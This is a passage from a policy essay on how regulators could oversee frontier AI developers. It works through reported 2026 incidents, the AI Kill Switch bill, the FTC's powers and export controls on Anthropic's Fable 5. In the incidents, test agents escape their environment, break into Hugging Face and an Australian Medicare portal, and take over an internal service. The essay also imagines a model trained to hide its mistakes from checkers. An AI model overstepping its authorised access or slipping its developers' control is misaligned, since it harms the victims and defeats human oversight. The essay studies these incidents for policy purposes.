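So no authority in the table passes all four tests. The authorities that understood intrusions had no power over OpenAI's experiments. Others had some power over OpenAI but no duty to look for the experiments and no way to know about them until they had gone wrong. This makes the weak reading more convincing for loss of control than for biological weapons, where a screening law for DNA suppliers could provide much of the protection. With loss of control, those most able to prevent harm are the developer and, to some extent, the possible victims, who could be anyone with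 a computer on the internet.

METR and Redwood probably came closest to passing the fourth test, since they could read what the agents had written to one another. But they had no power over OpenAI, which let them in by agreement, defined the period they studied, and could redact their findings. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), as reproduced by beSpacific, the investigators wrote that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions apart from exceptions they marked. A company with more to hide could have refused to let them in. Soon after OpenAI's announcement in July, METR called on AI companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers investigate or review the worst of them, The Decoder reports.

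### The Medicare portal

If an agent strays into the systems of a hospital or government health service, the victim does belong to a sector. This happened in Australia a few weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI gave a model an ordinary research task on public spending on medicines for skin diseases in the state of Victoria. When the model had trouble getting the figures, it entered non-public parts of a government statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance, according to Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano*. It ran commands there, looked at internal files and credentials, and saved files. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached medical records or data about individual patients.

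The model entered the portal on 18 June. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, OpenAI learned of this in August, during the review that followed the Hugging Face incident, and told the government on 10 September, 84 days after the breach, by emailing a publicly available address.

Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, had full authority over its portal throughout those 84 days and could have closed the weakness on the first day if it had known about it. Australia's data breach law would not have helped, because it applies only to personal information and puts the duty to report on the organisation that holds the data. The victim's regulator can only enforce duties that depend on somebody noticing the incident, and only OpenAI had clear evidence of it.

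A parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI in Sydney on 6 October. Sam Altman, the chief executive, declined to appear and sent the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, who apologised. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Kwon agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. He said the company had delayed because it wanted to understand the facts first. By then OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed data within at least five Australian government websites, and had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

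Kwon also said OpenAI had not called a minister because staff had treated the breach as a technical matter and looked for their technical counterparts, according to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*. This mistake is believable, and a law that named the person to call would have prevented it.

Most of the Australian government's other options came after the fact. It set up a taskforce, began a review of its own computer security, and considered whether OpenAI had broken Australian law. It was also considering mandatory reporting of AI incidents, which OpenAI told the committee it would welcome. None of these steps let an Australian official inspect a test inside OpenAI or stop one.

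The breach does offer some support for sectoral regulation. Kwon called it "not super-sophisticated", which suggests that better security on the portal might have prevented it. A government can order its own agencies to improve their security, which would also keep out criminals. But nobody could have guessed that a question about skin medicines would end in a break-in at Medicare, so the government would have to require the same of every website an agent might try.

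Better monitoring by the developer helped with all of them at once. By October OpenAI was watching its training runs in real time, and it told the New South Wales government about another hack within 48 hours. OpenAI did this voluntarily, so it could presumably reverse the change.

### Whether the AI Kill Switch Act would have applied

Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced a bill on this kind of risk, which the U.S. House of Representatives recorded as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. Nextgov's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026) presented it as a response to the attack, and Lieu's *AI is already too powerful* (2026) opens its case for the bill with an account of the break-in. But the bill was drafted before the break-in was public, since the sponsor's copy of the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch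 Act* (2026) is stamped 13 July, the day the break-in ended and three days before Hugging Face announced it.

The bill would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most expensive AI systems and to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. After such an incident, the department, acting through CISA's director, could order a shutdown, which would make CISA a model-level regulator. A company that defied the order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

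An incident has to satisfy several definitions before any of this applies.

| Condition in the bill | The Hugging Face incident |
|---|---|
| The system took more than $100 million of computing power to develop | Plausible, since the research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol |
| The company offers such technology to third parties and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year | True of OpenAI's commercial models, but not of the research model |
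| The event happened "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" | Doubtful, since the agents were taking a test |
| The event involved resisting a shutdown, hiding from monitoring, loss of control, or unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage | Loss of control, most likely |

The bill may cover an internal model despite the condition about third parties. That condition determines which companies the bill covers, and the duties then apply to "a covered technology of such covered entity". OpenAI could qualify through its commercial models and owe the same duties for the research model. This reading also fits the revenue test better. If the test applied to each model separately, a new model would be exempt until it had been on sale for a year, which the sponsors probably didn't want. The bill would still not cover a company that sold nothing and kept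 all its models for itself.

The exclusion for testing is harder to get around. Red-teaming means deliberately attacking or provoking a system to find its weaknesses. The bill defines it as structured testing that, among other things, takes place "in a controlled environment". A government lawyer could argue that the agents had left any controlled environment once they were inside Hugging Face's servers, so the exclusion no longer protected OpenAI.

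The words "or other structured testing" weaken that otherwise appealing argument. The definition of red-teaming lists a controlled environment as a separate requirement, which would be unnecessary if all structured testing took place in one. The bill therefore seems to accept that some structured testing is uncontrolled, and it excludes that too. A court might still decide that attacking another company is not testing in any ordinary sense, but OpenAI would have a respectable case to the contrary, and the department might not want to issue an emergency order that depended on winning this point.

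One of OpenAI's agents also tried and failed to get onto the internet during a training run in May. A training run isn't obviously a test, so the bill might cover that failed attempt but not the successful attack in July. The department could not easily correct this, because the bill lets it update the definitions of covered companies and covered technology but not the definition of an incident.

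Removing the exclusion altogether could discourage testing. Developers provoke bad behaviour in tests on purpose, and if every provoked refusal to shut down counted as an incident, a company could reduce its paperwork by testing less. A narrower exclusion might work better, covering only conduct that stays within the systems the developer has made part of the test. The attack on Hugging Face and the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own software service in June would then count as incidents. The number of reports would probably be manageable. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the state's complaint, OpenAI told California's attorney general it had lost control of agents during testing more than 80 times.

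Even then, action under the bill might come too late. If the 15 days had started with the alert of 27 June, OpenAI's report would have been due on 12 July, the day after the agents got into Hugging Face. If they had started in late May, when an internal team noticed unauthorised internet access, the report would have been due about a month before the attack. Whether a report arrives in time therefore depends largely on how minor an event can trigger the deadline. The department could order a shutdown only after deciding that an incident had occurred, and by the time OpenAI understood what had happened, it was already stopping the tests itself.

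OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test on 27 June but advised that it wasn't necessary, so the lack of a way to shut the model down wasn't the main failure either. The duty to be able to shut systems down would still have had some value, because on 29 July OpenAI found and shut down another copy from the same family of models, six days after staff had reported that all work with the family was over.

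### The case for treating the breaches as ordinary intrusions

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He dismissed "science fiction fantasies of rogue AI systems run amok" and blamed a company culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). His account closely matches the view of a sceptic about premise 3, which is that a company ran a dangerous experiment in a badly built enclosure, the experiment got out, and the law has long dealt with such companies.

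The sceptic can point to several kinds of law. If staff had knowingly let the agents continue, they might have committed a crime. OpenAI was a customer of Hugging Face, so it may have broken a contract. Hugging Face could sue for negligence, and California is already arguing that unsafe testing is a public nuisance and an unfair business practice. The Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that the state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified.

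OpenAI's behaviour gives this view some support. Before any court had considered the matter, the company had withdrawn the research model, rebuilt much of its test environment and begun telling other victims. By October it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search old records for similar incidents. Fear of lawsuits and bad publicity may well have contributed to these steps, and a regulator would probably have added little in those months beyond a deadline.

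The harm was also modest compared with the risks that worry supporters of premise 4. The intruders reached five customer datasets, according to Hugging Face's account in SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*. A Hugging Face employee said the agent "wasn't trying to break things", Fortune (2026) reported. A court can set damages for harm like this, and OpenAI can pay them.

The reply is that the company responsible is not always identifiable to the victim. Hugging Face knew that an AI agent had attacked it but did not know which company's, and it found out because OpenAI went looking. Services Australia did not know that it had a case at all. According to the complaint, as reported by SGGP, OpenAI admitted more than 80 losses of control to California's investigators but had made only 27 of them public. If each disclosure can bring a lawsuit, a developer has some reason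 to look less carefully. A duty to notify victims, with heavy penalties for concealment, would certainly help, and a sceptic can argue that it would solve the problem without a regulator for models. But someone would still have to check that developers were looking for incidents, and the victims can't do that.

Speed is a bigger problem for the sceptic. The agents took under 13 hours to go from running code on one of Hugging Face's machines to having administrative control in several parts of its network. California filed its lawsuit 126 days after the attack ended. Nobody expects courts to move as fast as an intrusion, and the threat of a lawsuit can make companies careful in advance. But it did not make OpenAI careful enough in June, when its staff had the evidence and let the test continue.

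The US Select Agent Program inspects laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens before anything escapes, because damages paid later would be little use if a pathogen spread. Whether AI tests should be treated the same way depends on how bad an escape could be, and the evidence on that is incomplete. The July attack showed that agents under test can get out, cooperate and break into a company that was defending itself. It did not show that they could cause a disaster, and OpenAI attributes it to a rare combination of events, including impossible tasks and unusually persistent models. But OpenAI has itself counted more than 80 losses of control, and Reuters mentions similar incidents at Anthropic and Meta.

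An inspector might also have missed the problem. OpenAI's own responders, who knew the system far better than a visiting official would, saw the activity on 27 June and misjudged it. A standing rule on how to run such tests seems more promising than inspection. OpenAI says it has since introduced monitoring that checks the agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, and that this would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. A regulator could have required similar monitoring before allowing agents with hacking skills to run without safeguards. But the regulator would have needed staff who recognised the need for it in early 2026, when OpenAI apparently did not.

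## The objection that existing powers already reach developers

Some US agencies have powers that aren't tied to any industry. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can sue most kinds of company for treating consumers unfairly, and the Commerce Department can restrict exports of many sensitive technologies. The comparison so far, between sectoral regulators and a body that oversees models, has not included these agencies. If their powers are good enough, premises 1 to 3 could all be true and the United States would still need no new law, because it would already have the body that premise 4 calls for.

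The US government turned both powers on AI developers in 2026, so there is now some evidence of how they work.

### The FTC's test for an unfair practice

The FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices. A practice is unfair if it meets three conditions:

- It causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers.
- The consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury.
- Benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh the injury.

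Suppose a developer releases an AI agent that handles people's email and payments, without testing whether a stranger can take it over by hiding instructions in a web page. Thieves do this, and 40,000 customers lose an average of $250 each. The $10 million total is surely substantial, and the customers could not examine the agent themselves. A clear warning might have made the loss avoidable, though many people would not have known what to do with it.

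The third condition requires comparing the injury with what people gained because the developer skipped the test. That gain is much less than the value of the whole product. Say the test would have cost $1 million and delayed the release by a month, and a million customers valued the extra month at $5 each. The benefit is then $6 million, less than the injury, so the practice was unfair. If they valued the month at $10 each, the benefit would be $11 million and the FTC would lose.

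The developer could argue that thieves caused the harm. That defence failed in a similar case in 2015, when a federal appeals court let the FTC sue the hotel group Wyndham over weak computer security, even though hackers had stolen the customers' data.

Deception is often easier to prove. If a developer falsely advertises that it tested a model thoroughly, the FTC needs to show only that the claim would mislead reasonable people about something that matters to them. But a developer can reduce the risk of such a case by promising less.

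The FTC can also demand information without suspecting anyone of breaking the law. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, to report on how they tested chatbots that act as companions. It could presumably ask every frontier developer for the results of its safety tests.

### The investigation of 2026

A senior FTC official confirmed on 30 September that the agency was conducting an industry-wide investigation of AI developers, according to a Reuters report carried by BNN Bloomberg, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). The investigation began in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*.

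On 14 October the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI compulsory demands of more than 50 pages each. The demands cover safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The request for marketing materials suggests that the FTC is considering deception as well as unfairness. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). By 4 November it had taken no action against either company.

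FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has suggested that developers should be liable when agents they instruct in cybersecurity tests end up hacking someone, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms*. Infobae reports that he told Reuters that logs showed the systems following instructions, not acting on their own. If he is right, a case against a developer would be fairly ordinary, because the company's own instructions would have caused the injury.

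But the FTC's view of these cases can change with its membership. In 2024 it accused Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool, of an unfair practice because customers could use the tool to produce fake product reviews. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, dissented. Rytr settled, and in December 2025 the FTC under Ferguson cancelled the settlement order.

### Remote risks and unreleased models

The test works well for the stolen $10 million but much less well for the risks behind premise 3. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of enabling an attack that kills a million people. The expected toll is 1,000 deaths, but the model will almost certainly not enable the attack, so it's unclear whether it is "likely to cause" injury.

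In its case against LabMD, a medical laboratory that had exposed patients' records, the FTC argued that a low probability of harm can be enough if the harm would be severe. A federal appeals court was unconvinced, and said in 2016 that it did not read the word "likely" to include something with a low likelihood. This was a preliminary ruling from one court, so another could disagree, but a developer's lawyers would cite it.

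In 2018 the Eleventh Circuit threw out the FTC's order against LabMD because the order required "reasonable" security without saying what the company had to do. An order telling a developer to make its model reasonably safe could fail for the same reason. To avoid that, the FTC would have to specify the tests or safeguards, so it would need staff who know which ones work.

The FTC would also have difficulty policing conduct before release, because the developer has not yet sold consumers anything. The FTC Act doesn't strictly require a sale, and an agent that escapes from a test can harm outsiders. For example, the agents that broke into Hugging Face reached some of its customers' data, and the FTC could argue that these customers were injured consumers who could not have protected themselves. It would have a harder time if a test went badly wrong but, by luck, harmed nobody outside the company.

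The Pulse of NH's *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) says FTC investigations can result in civil penalties. For a first unfair practice, however, the agency usually has to obtain an order and can seek penalties only if the company then violates it. Private lawsuits and state attorneys general fill part of this gap. Eight states sued OpenAI under consumer protection law in October, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

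### How the Commerce Department stopped Fable 5

Export controls took effect much faster. Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, was Anthropic's most capable public model. On 12 June 2026, a few days after Fable 5's release, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence for any foreign national to have access to either model, in the United States or abroad. This included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone within hours.

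The two sides disagree about why this happened. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) takes the government's account from David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser. In that account, a trusted partner had shown officials a way around Fable's safeguards that could produce a working cyber weapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon, an investor in Anthropic. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export controls when the company refused.

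Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes a narrow trick that found a few minor, already known flaws. The company said that other public models could find them without any trick, and that the letter gave no details of the government's concern. Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the demonstration.

On 26 June the government let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, which had lasted 18 days. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) reports that Anthropic began restoring Fable 5 to the public the next day but offered Mythos 5 only to vetted American organisations. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls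 On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos* (2026), neither side explained what technical changes led to the reversal, so other developers could not learn from the episode what they would have to do.

### Whether using a model is an export

The legal basis was uncertain at first because the letter was secret. Bloomberg published it on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines it. Commerce had used an "is informed" letter, by which it tells one company that it needs a licence for a transaction that did not previously require one. The department had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. They take effect immediately, without public consultation.

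The letter cited two provisions. One lets Commerce control items meant for military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia and China. This is an odd basis for an order that covered every foreign national, including Canadians and Danes. The other, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows temporary controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which seems to fit the order better.

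Either way, Commerce needed an export. Its "deemed export" rule treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Handing over a model's weights would probably count, but a Fable user receives only answers to her questions, never the weights. The Harvard essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the technology, since potential access alone is not enough under the department's own rules.

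Some arguments support the government. *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) points out that export controls have long covered intangible technology. Someone who asks a model enough questions can also use the answers to train a copycat, so access may gradually give away part of the technology. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers might be controlled technology, for instance if they explained how to build a tool for cyber attacks. That would justify controls on those answers, but to justify blocking the whole model, Commerce would also have to show that Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to catch them.

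In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of American technology. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law did not clearly cover such use. A company sued over the Fable order on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which removed much of the reason for a court to decide the case.

Even if the order was lawful, it was an awkward way to make a model safer. Export officials normally check that goods stay where the buyer said they would. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* observes that a cloud service has no physical site to inspect, and that nothing in the order stopped an American from passing Fable's answers to a foreigner. American users lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users. If it had checked nationality, an American who wanted to start an epidemic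 could have kept using Fable.

The order applied to Anthropic's foreign staff, so the power did cover some internal use, which the FTC's test hardly covers. Rozenshtein notes that controls on employees could exclude researchers needed to fix the problem that worries the government. And a developer with an entirely American staff could run the same dangerous experiment without exporting anything.

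The export controls directive to Anthropic defeated the strong reading of the argument. But Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) warns that, without broader safety rules, Commerce may have only private, one-off directives to use. The government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. Earlier in the year, the Pentagon had also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, though a federal judge later put that designation on hold. Some observers therefore suspected that officials were singling out a company they disliked. They may be wrong, but the suspicion is hard to disprove when there is no published standard for using the power.

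### The executive order and the accord

Ten days before the Fable letter, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that took a gentler approach. It lets developers ask the government whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model", which the director of the National Security Agency decides. Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, and can help choose those partners.

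The order required federal agencies to design this process within 60 days, but it does not bind developers. Under its terms, nothing in the section authorises compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that officials had earlier compared their plans to an "FDA for AI". President Biden's 2023 order, by contrast, used the Defense Production Act to make developers report their test results.

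The Fable suspension did not contradict the June order, because another clause leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched. But the suspension probably made "voluntary" requests harder to refuse. Channel NewsAsia's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* reports that later that month OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. OpenAI could have refused, but a competitor had just lost its best product overnight. Sam Altman said he didn't mind extensive testing but disliked "the government picking the customers".

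A defender of existing powers might count this as a success, since officials got early caution without a statute. But an informal request has no standard, no deadline and no obvious route of appeal, and a later administration can stop asking.

The White House accord of 29 September has even less legal force. Trump signed it with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Asked whether it was binding, Trump said it was "morally" binding. News of the FTC investigation came the next day (Ruberry, 2026, *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms*).

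The FTC could indirectly enforce parts of the accord. If a company falsely told customers that an outside auditor had checked its safety controls, the FTC could treat the statement as deceptive, as it has long done with broken privacy promises. But it couldn't use this method against a company that quietly left the accord and stopped mentioning it.

A White House task force that Ferguson co-chairs has since ordered all AI companies to report safety incidents immediately, according to Infobae. The order resembles the reporting duty that was missing during the Hugging Face attack, but a president's task force can't bind private companies unless a statute gives it that power. Compliance may therefore be mostly voluntary.

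### How far courts let agencies stretch old statutes

Two recent Supreme Court decisions make it risky to address these weaknesses by reading the existing statutes more broadly. The FTC would take this risk if, for example, it declared that releasing any frontier model without its approval is unfair.

The Environmental Protection Agency had interpreted an old clause of the Clean Air Act as letting it push electricity generation from coal towards gas and renewables. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the US Supreme Court held that an agency claiming a power of such economic and political importance must point to clear authorisation from Congress. The Court doubted the agency's claim partly because the clause had rarely been used and Congress had repeatedly considered similar programmes without passing them.

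An FTC licensing scheme for AI would be vulnerable under the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authorization from Congress for agency powers of major economic and political significance. The ban on unfair practices dates from 1938 and doesn't mention licensing, and Congress has discussed AI bills for years. A lawsuit against one developer over one injury would be much safer legally, because the FTC routinely sues companies for harming consumers. The FTC would therefore keep most of its power to act after harm but might be unable to require approval of models beforehand, which matters more when the harm is irreversible.

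In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the 40-year practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. Judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. If the FTC again argued that "likely" covers a small chance of an enormous disaster, a judge could consider its view but would not have to defer to it.

Export controls are better protected from legal challenge. *Loper Bright* relied on the general statute under which courts review agency decisions, and Congress exempted the Export Control Reform Act from most of that statute. A challenger would have to make the harder argument that the order violated the Constitution or went plainly beyond the department's powers. Judges are also cautious in national security cases. There are limits, though. In February 2026, the Supreme Court held that a 1977 emergency powers statute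 did not let the president impose tariffs.

Together, the cases are a good reason for Congress to legislate, but they don't require a new agency. Congress could satisfy both decisions with a few sentences in the Export Control Reform Act saying that remote access counts as an export, or with an amendment that lets the FTC require tests before release. The bill Anthropic drafted would use the Commerce Department and a federal judge. In its complaint about the Fable order, Anthropic similarly said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in a statute.

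Congress can be clear about a power, as the Court wants, without naming each hazard, so Premise 2 need not create a difficulty here. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress may give agencies this kind of discretion, within limits that courts will enforce.

The table applies the four questions to the powers as they stood in autumn 2026 and to the earlier use of the Defense Production Act. It omits the question of duty because none of these powers requires an official to examine a particular frontier model or stop a dangerous one.

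| Power | Does it cover the developer? | Can officials act before harm? | Can they require a change? | Do they understand the hazard? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | Yes, if the FTC can show deception or likely injury to consumers | They can demand information and sue over likely injury, but remote risks are doubtful | Yes, if the order names specific steps | Well for fraud and data security, less clearly for frontier models |
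| Export controls | Yes for transfers of weights, disputed for remote use | Yes, within hours | Indirectly, by withholding a licence until the developer agrees | Partly, since another part of the Commerce Department tests models |
| Defense Production Act, as used under Biden | Yes | They can collect test results | Not through the reporting rule | Depends on who reads the reports |
| June 2026 executive order | Only if the developer volunteers | Yes, for up to 30 days before wider release | No | Yes for cyber attacks, but it does not cover other hazards |
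| White House accord | Six companies, without legal force | Only if the companies cooperate | No | Depends on the auditors |

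## The objection that harms surface in particular sectors

Some critics accept that no agency oversees AI developers closely, and think governments should mostly leave it that way. They argue that a model harms nobody until somebody uses it, for example to refuse a loan, misread a scan or empty a bank account, and that each of these uses falls within a sector that has its own rules. If they are right, premise 1 is true but unimportant, and the regulator proposed in premise 4 would be in the wrong place.

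The objection combines four claims, about context, existing institutions, defences and burdens. Supporters usually make them together, but any one could be true without the others.

### Harm depends on context

The best-known version of this objection comes from the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The text of the email might contain only a notice about an urgent project deadline. The harmful part is the linked page, which the model has no access to. To prevent the model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to prevent it from writing any emails.

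Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about disinformation. A model that refused to write anything false could still summarise real news stories for a propagandist, who would then add misleading context. They cite research which found that true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* considers letting a model read a user's messages and search history so that it could better judge the user's intentions. But that would create a new security risk, since anyone who hijacked the model might be able to read the messages and history too.

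Safety engineers have a related worry because they traditionally assess a system in the setting where people will use it (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025, *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*). An assessment of a self-driving car, for example, depends on the roads and the weather. Nobody can assess every use of a general-purpose model this way before its release. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) asks how a tester could predict what a system will do with a tool that doesn't exist yet.

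Narayanan and Kapoor make an exception for sexual images of children, which are harmful in any context. They originally made another for sexual images of adults who had not consented, but withdrew it because a model cannot determine whether someone consented. They still think a blanket refusal to generate nudes is worthwhile, because it inconveniences users much less than a refusal to write emails would. So a restriction on a model can be sensible even when harm depends on context, if it blocks few harmless uses. Cullen (2024) reasonably concludes in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some precautions belong in the model and others in the product or its surroundings.

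### Sectoral rules and the powers they lack

A bank that turns down applicants because of their race breaks the law whether a clerk or a computer made the decision. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor say that most high-risk sectors are already heavily regulated in this way, and that regulators are right to concentrate on AI's use more than its development. They make an exception for some rules on developers, such as transparency requirements. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz goes further in a16z's *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, which compares AI to a hammer. The law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer, and has no separate regime for making hammers. (The firm invests in AI start-ups, which would benefit from lighter rules on developers.)

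Existing agencies often lack the powers that this claim depends on. Engler (2023), in Brookings' *A comprehensive and distributed approach to AI regulation*, gives the example of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination at work but could not directly enforce it against a company that built and sold a discriminatory hiring system. Similarly, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act did not cover companies that sold algorithmic credit scores.

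Engler's solution is to strengthen the sectoral agencies. Each could demand data, code and documents from the developers and users of any system that significantly affects its field. It could also write binding rules for a type of system, after showing that:

- the systems threaten people's access to health care, economic opportunities or essential services;
- they affect a large number of people, or more than a quarter of some particular group, such as one occupation;
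- they affect decisions or processes that the agency already regulates.

The employment commission could then examine the software that ranks job applicants and require its makers to test it for discrimination before selling it. Engler prefers this to a central regulator for algorithms, which would leave one agency responsible for the human part of a hiring decision and another for the software's part, although nobody can really separate the two parts.

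Engler's proposal is a serious answer to premise 1, because it extends sectoral powers to developers. But it would do little about the risks behind premise 3. Advice on making a pathogen doesn't threaten anyone's access to a job or a mortgage, and a research model that a developer keeps for itself doesn't affect any process that an agency already regulates. Engler also admits that writing the rules could take years, that they would lag behind new kinds of system, and that his proposal doesn't give agencies the staff they lack.

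### Defences near the target

Mail providers scan messages, browsers warn about dangerous sites, and employers train their staff. These measures can stop scam emails from working even if nobody can stop criminals from writing convincing ones. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that the main defences against misuse should be of this kind, because these work whether or not attackers use AI. For biology, they favour controls at the point of purchase, such as screening DNA orders.

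Kapoor and Narayanan restated the argument in 2026 in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. When worms began spreading across the internet, they recall, companies responded successfully by paying people to report flaws, improving browsers and operating systems, and repairing software faster, rather than by restricting computers. The response went badly for a while, when 15-year-olds could take down leading shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that government action might have reduced the damage, and that many schools, hospitals and small public agencies are still poorly defended.

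These concessions matter a good deal because a defence works only if someone pays for it. Bank supervisors can make banks spend money on security, but a village school may have no supervisor with that power and no money to spend. In 2024 Narayanan and Kapoor also acknowledged that downstream defences impose a great cost on the rest of society. The school, for example, has to buy a better email filter even though it didn't build the model and doesn't profit from it.

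### Harmless uses and copied weights

A rule on a model affects everyone who uses it. If a developer makes the model useless for finding software flaws, both attackers and the people who fix those flaws lose that use of it. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2024), says that if the law makes developers liable for every misuse of a general tool, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams will be able to build such tools.

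The rules may also fail to stop capabilities from spreading. The main techniques for building models are well known, and Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the capabilities of the best models become widely available within a few months. A criminal with a copy of a model's weights can ignore any licence. To keep capabilities scarce, governments would have to restrict downloadable models and perhaps research, and then tighten the restrictions as training got cheaper.

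This is a strong argument against relying only on rules for models. But a few months can be valuable, as they were in April 2026, when Anthropic's partners used Mythos Preview to find flaws before attackers had a similar tool. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that voluntary testing before release could give defenders more time, if done well. They worry more about precautionary interventions that restrict companies not directly responsible for the harm and bypass the normal lawmaking process. The export order against Fable 5 fits that description fairly well. A statute requiring developers to report their test results would fit it much less, so the leading critics of model-level rules could accept some of them.

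### Faults that users cannot detect

Ball and Ramakrishnan, who would regulate large developers as companies, reply that some of the most worrying risks of frontier AI cannot sensibly be handled at the point of use. If a model learned during training to hide its mistakes from people who check its work, an accountant using it would see tidy accounts. She could not inspect the training, and a law telling her to use AI responsibly would not help her find the fault. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that relying on rules for users makes even less sense when a model might blackmail or defraud them.

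Use-based rules also require legislators to decide in advance which uses matter. In evidence published on openparliament.ca, a witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee compared regulating ChatGPT's uses one at a time to a losing game of whac-a-mole, but only for the more extreme risks.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer the point about training in *AI as Normal Technology*. They call catastrophic misalignment speculative and treat deception as an engineering problem that developers already test for. They expect organisations to try a system on unimportant work before trusting it with important decisions, so a system that badly misinterpreted its instructions would fail early. They also think defences against human attackers will provide some protection against a misaligned system.

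The last point is plausible, since better security stops any kind of intruder. But the break-in at Hugging Face is a problem for the rest of the answer, because it happened during the kind of testing that was supposed to reveal bad behaviour safely.

### Whether the Texas bill shows that use rules cost more

Ball and Ramakrishnan dispute the idea that use-based rules place a lighter burden on the AI industry, citing the Texas bill HB 1709. The bill would have required companies to write a risk management plan and an impact assessment for each use of AI in decisions about matters such as jobs and banking.

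The difficulty was the bill's definition of a decision, which covered anything that could materially affect someone's access to a job or service, or the terms on which they got it. When a business advertises a job on social media, an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement, and people who never see it are unlikely to apply. The business might therefore have had to write an impact assessment for the advertisement. Ball and Ramakrishnan think even an employer who used a chatbot to help draft the job description could have had to write one.

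Ball and Ramakrishnan describe the employer in the example as a small business. This seems to be a slip, because by their own account the bill's duties for users applied only to corporations too large to count as small businesses. The example still works for a larger employer. A court might also have rejected such a strange result, but they note that the employer could only have hoped for that.

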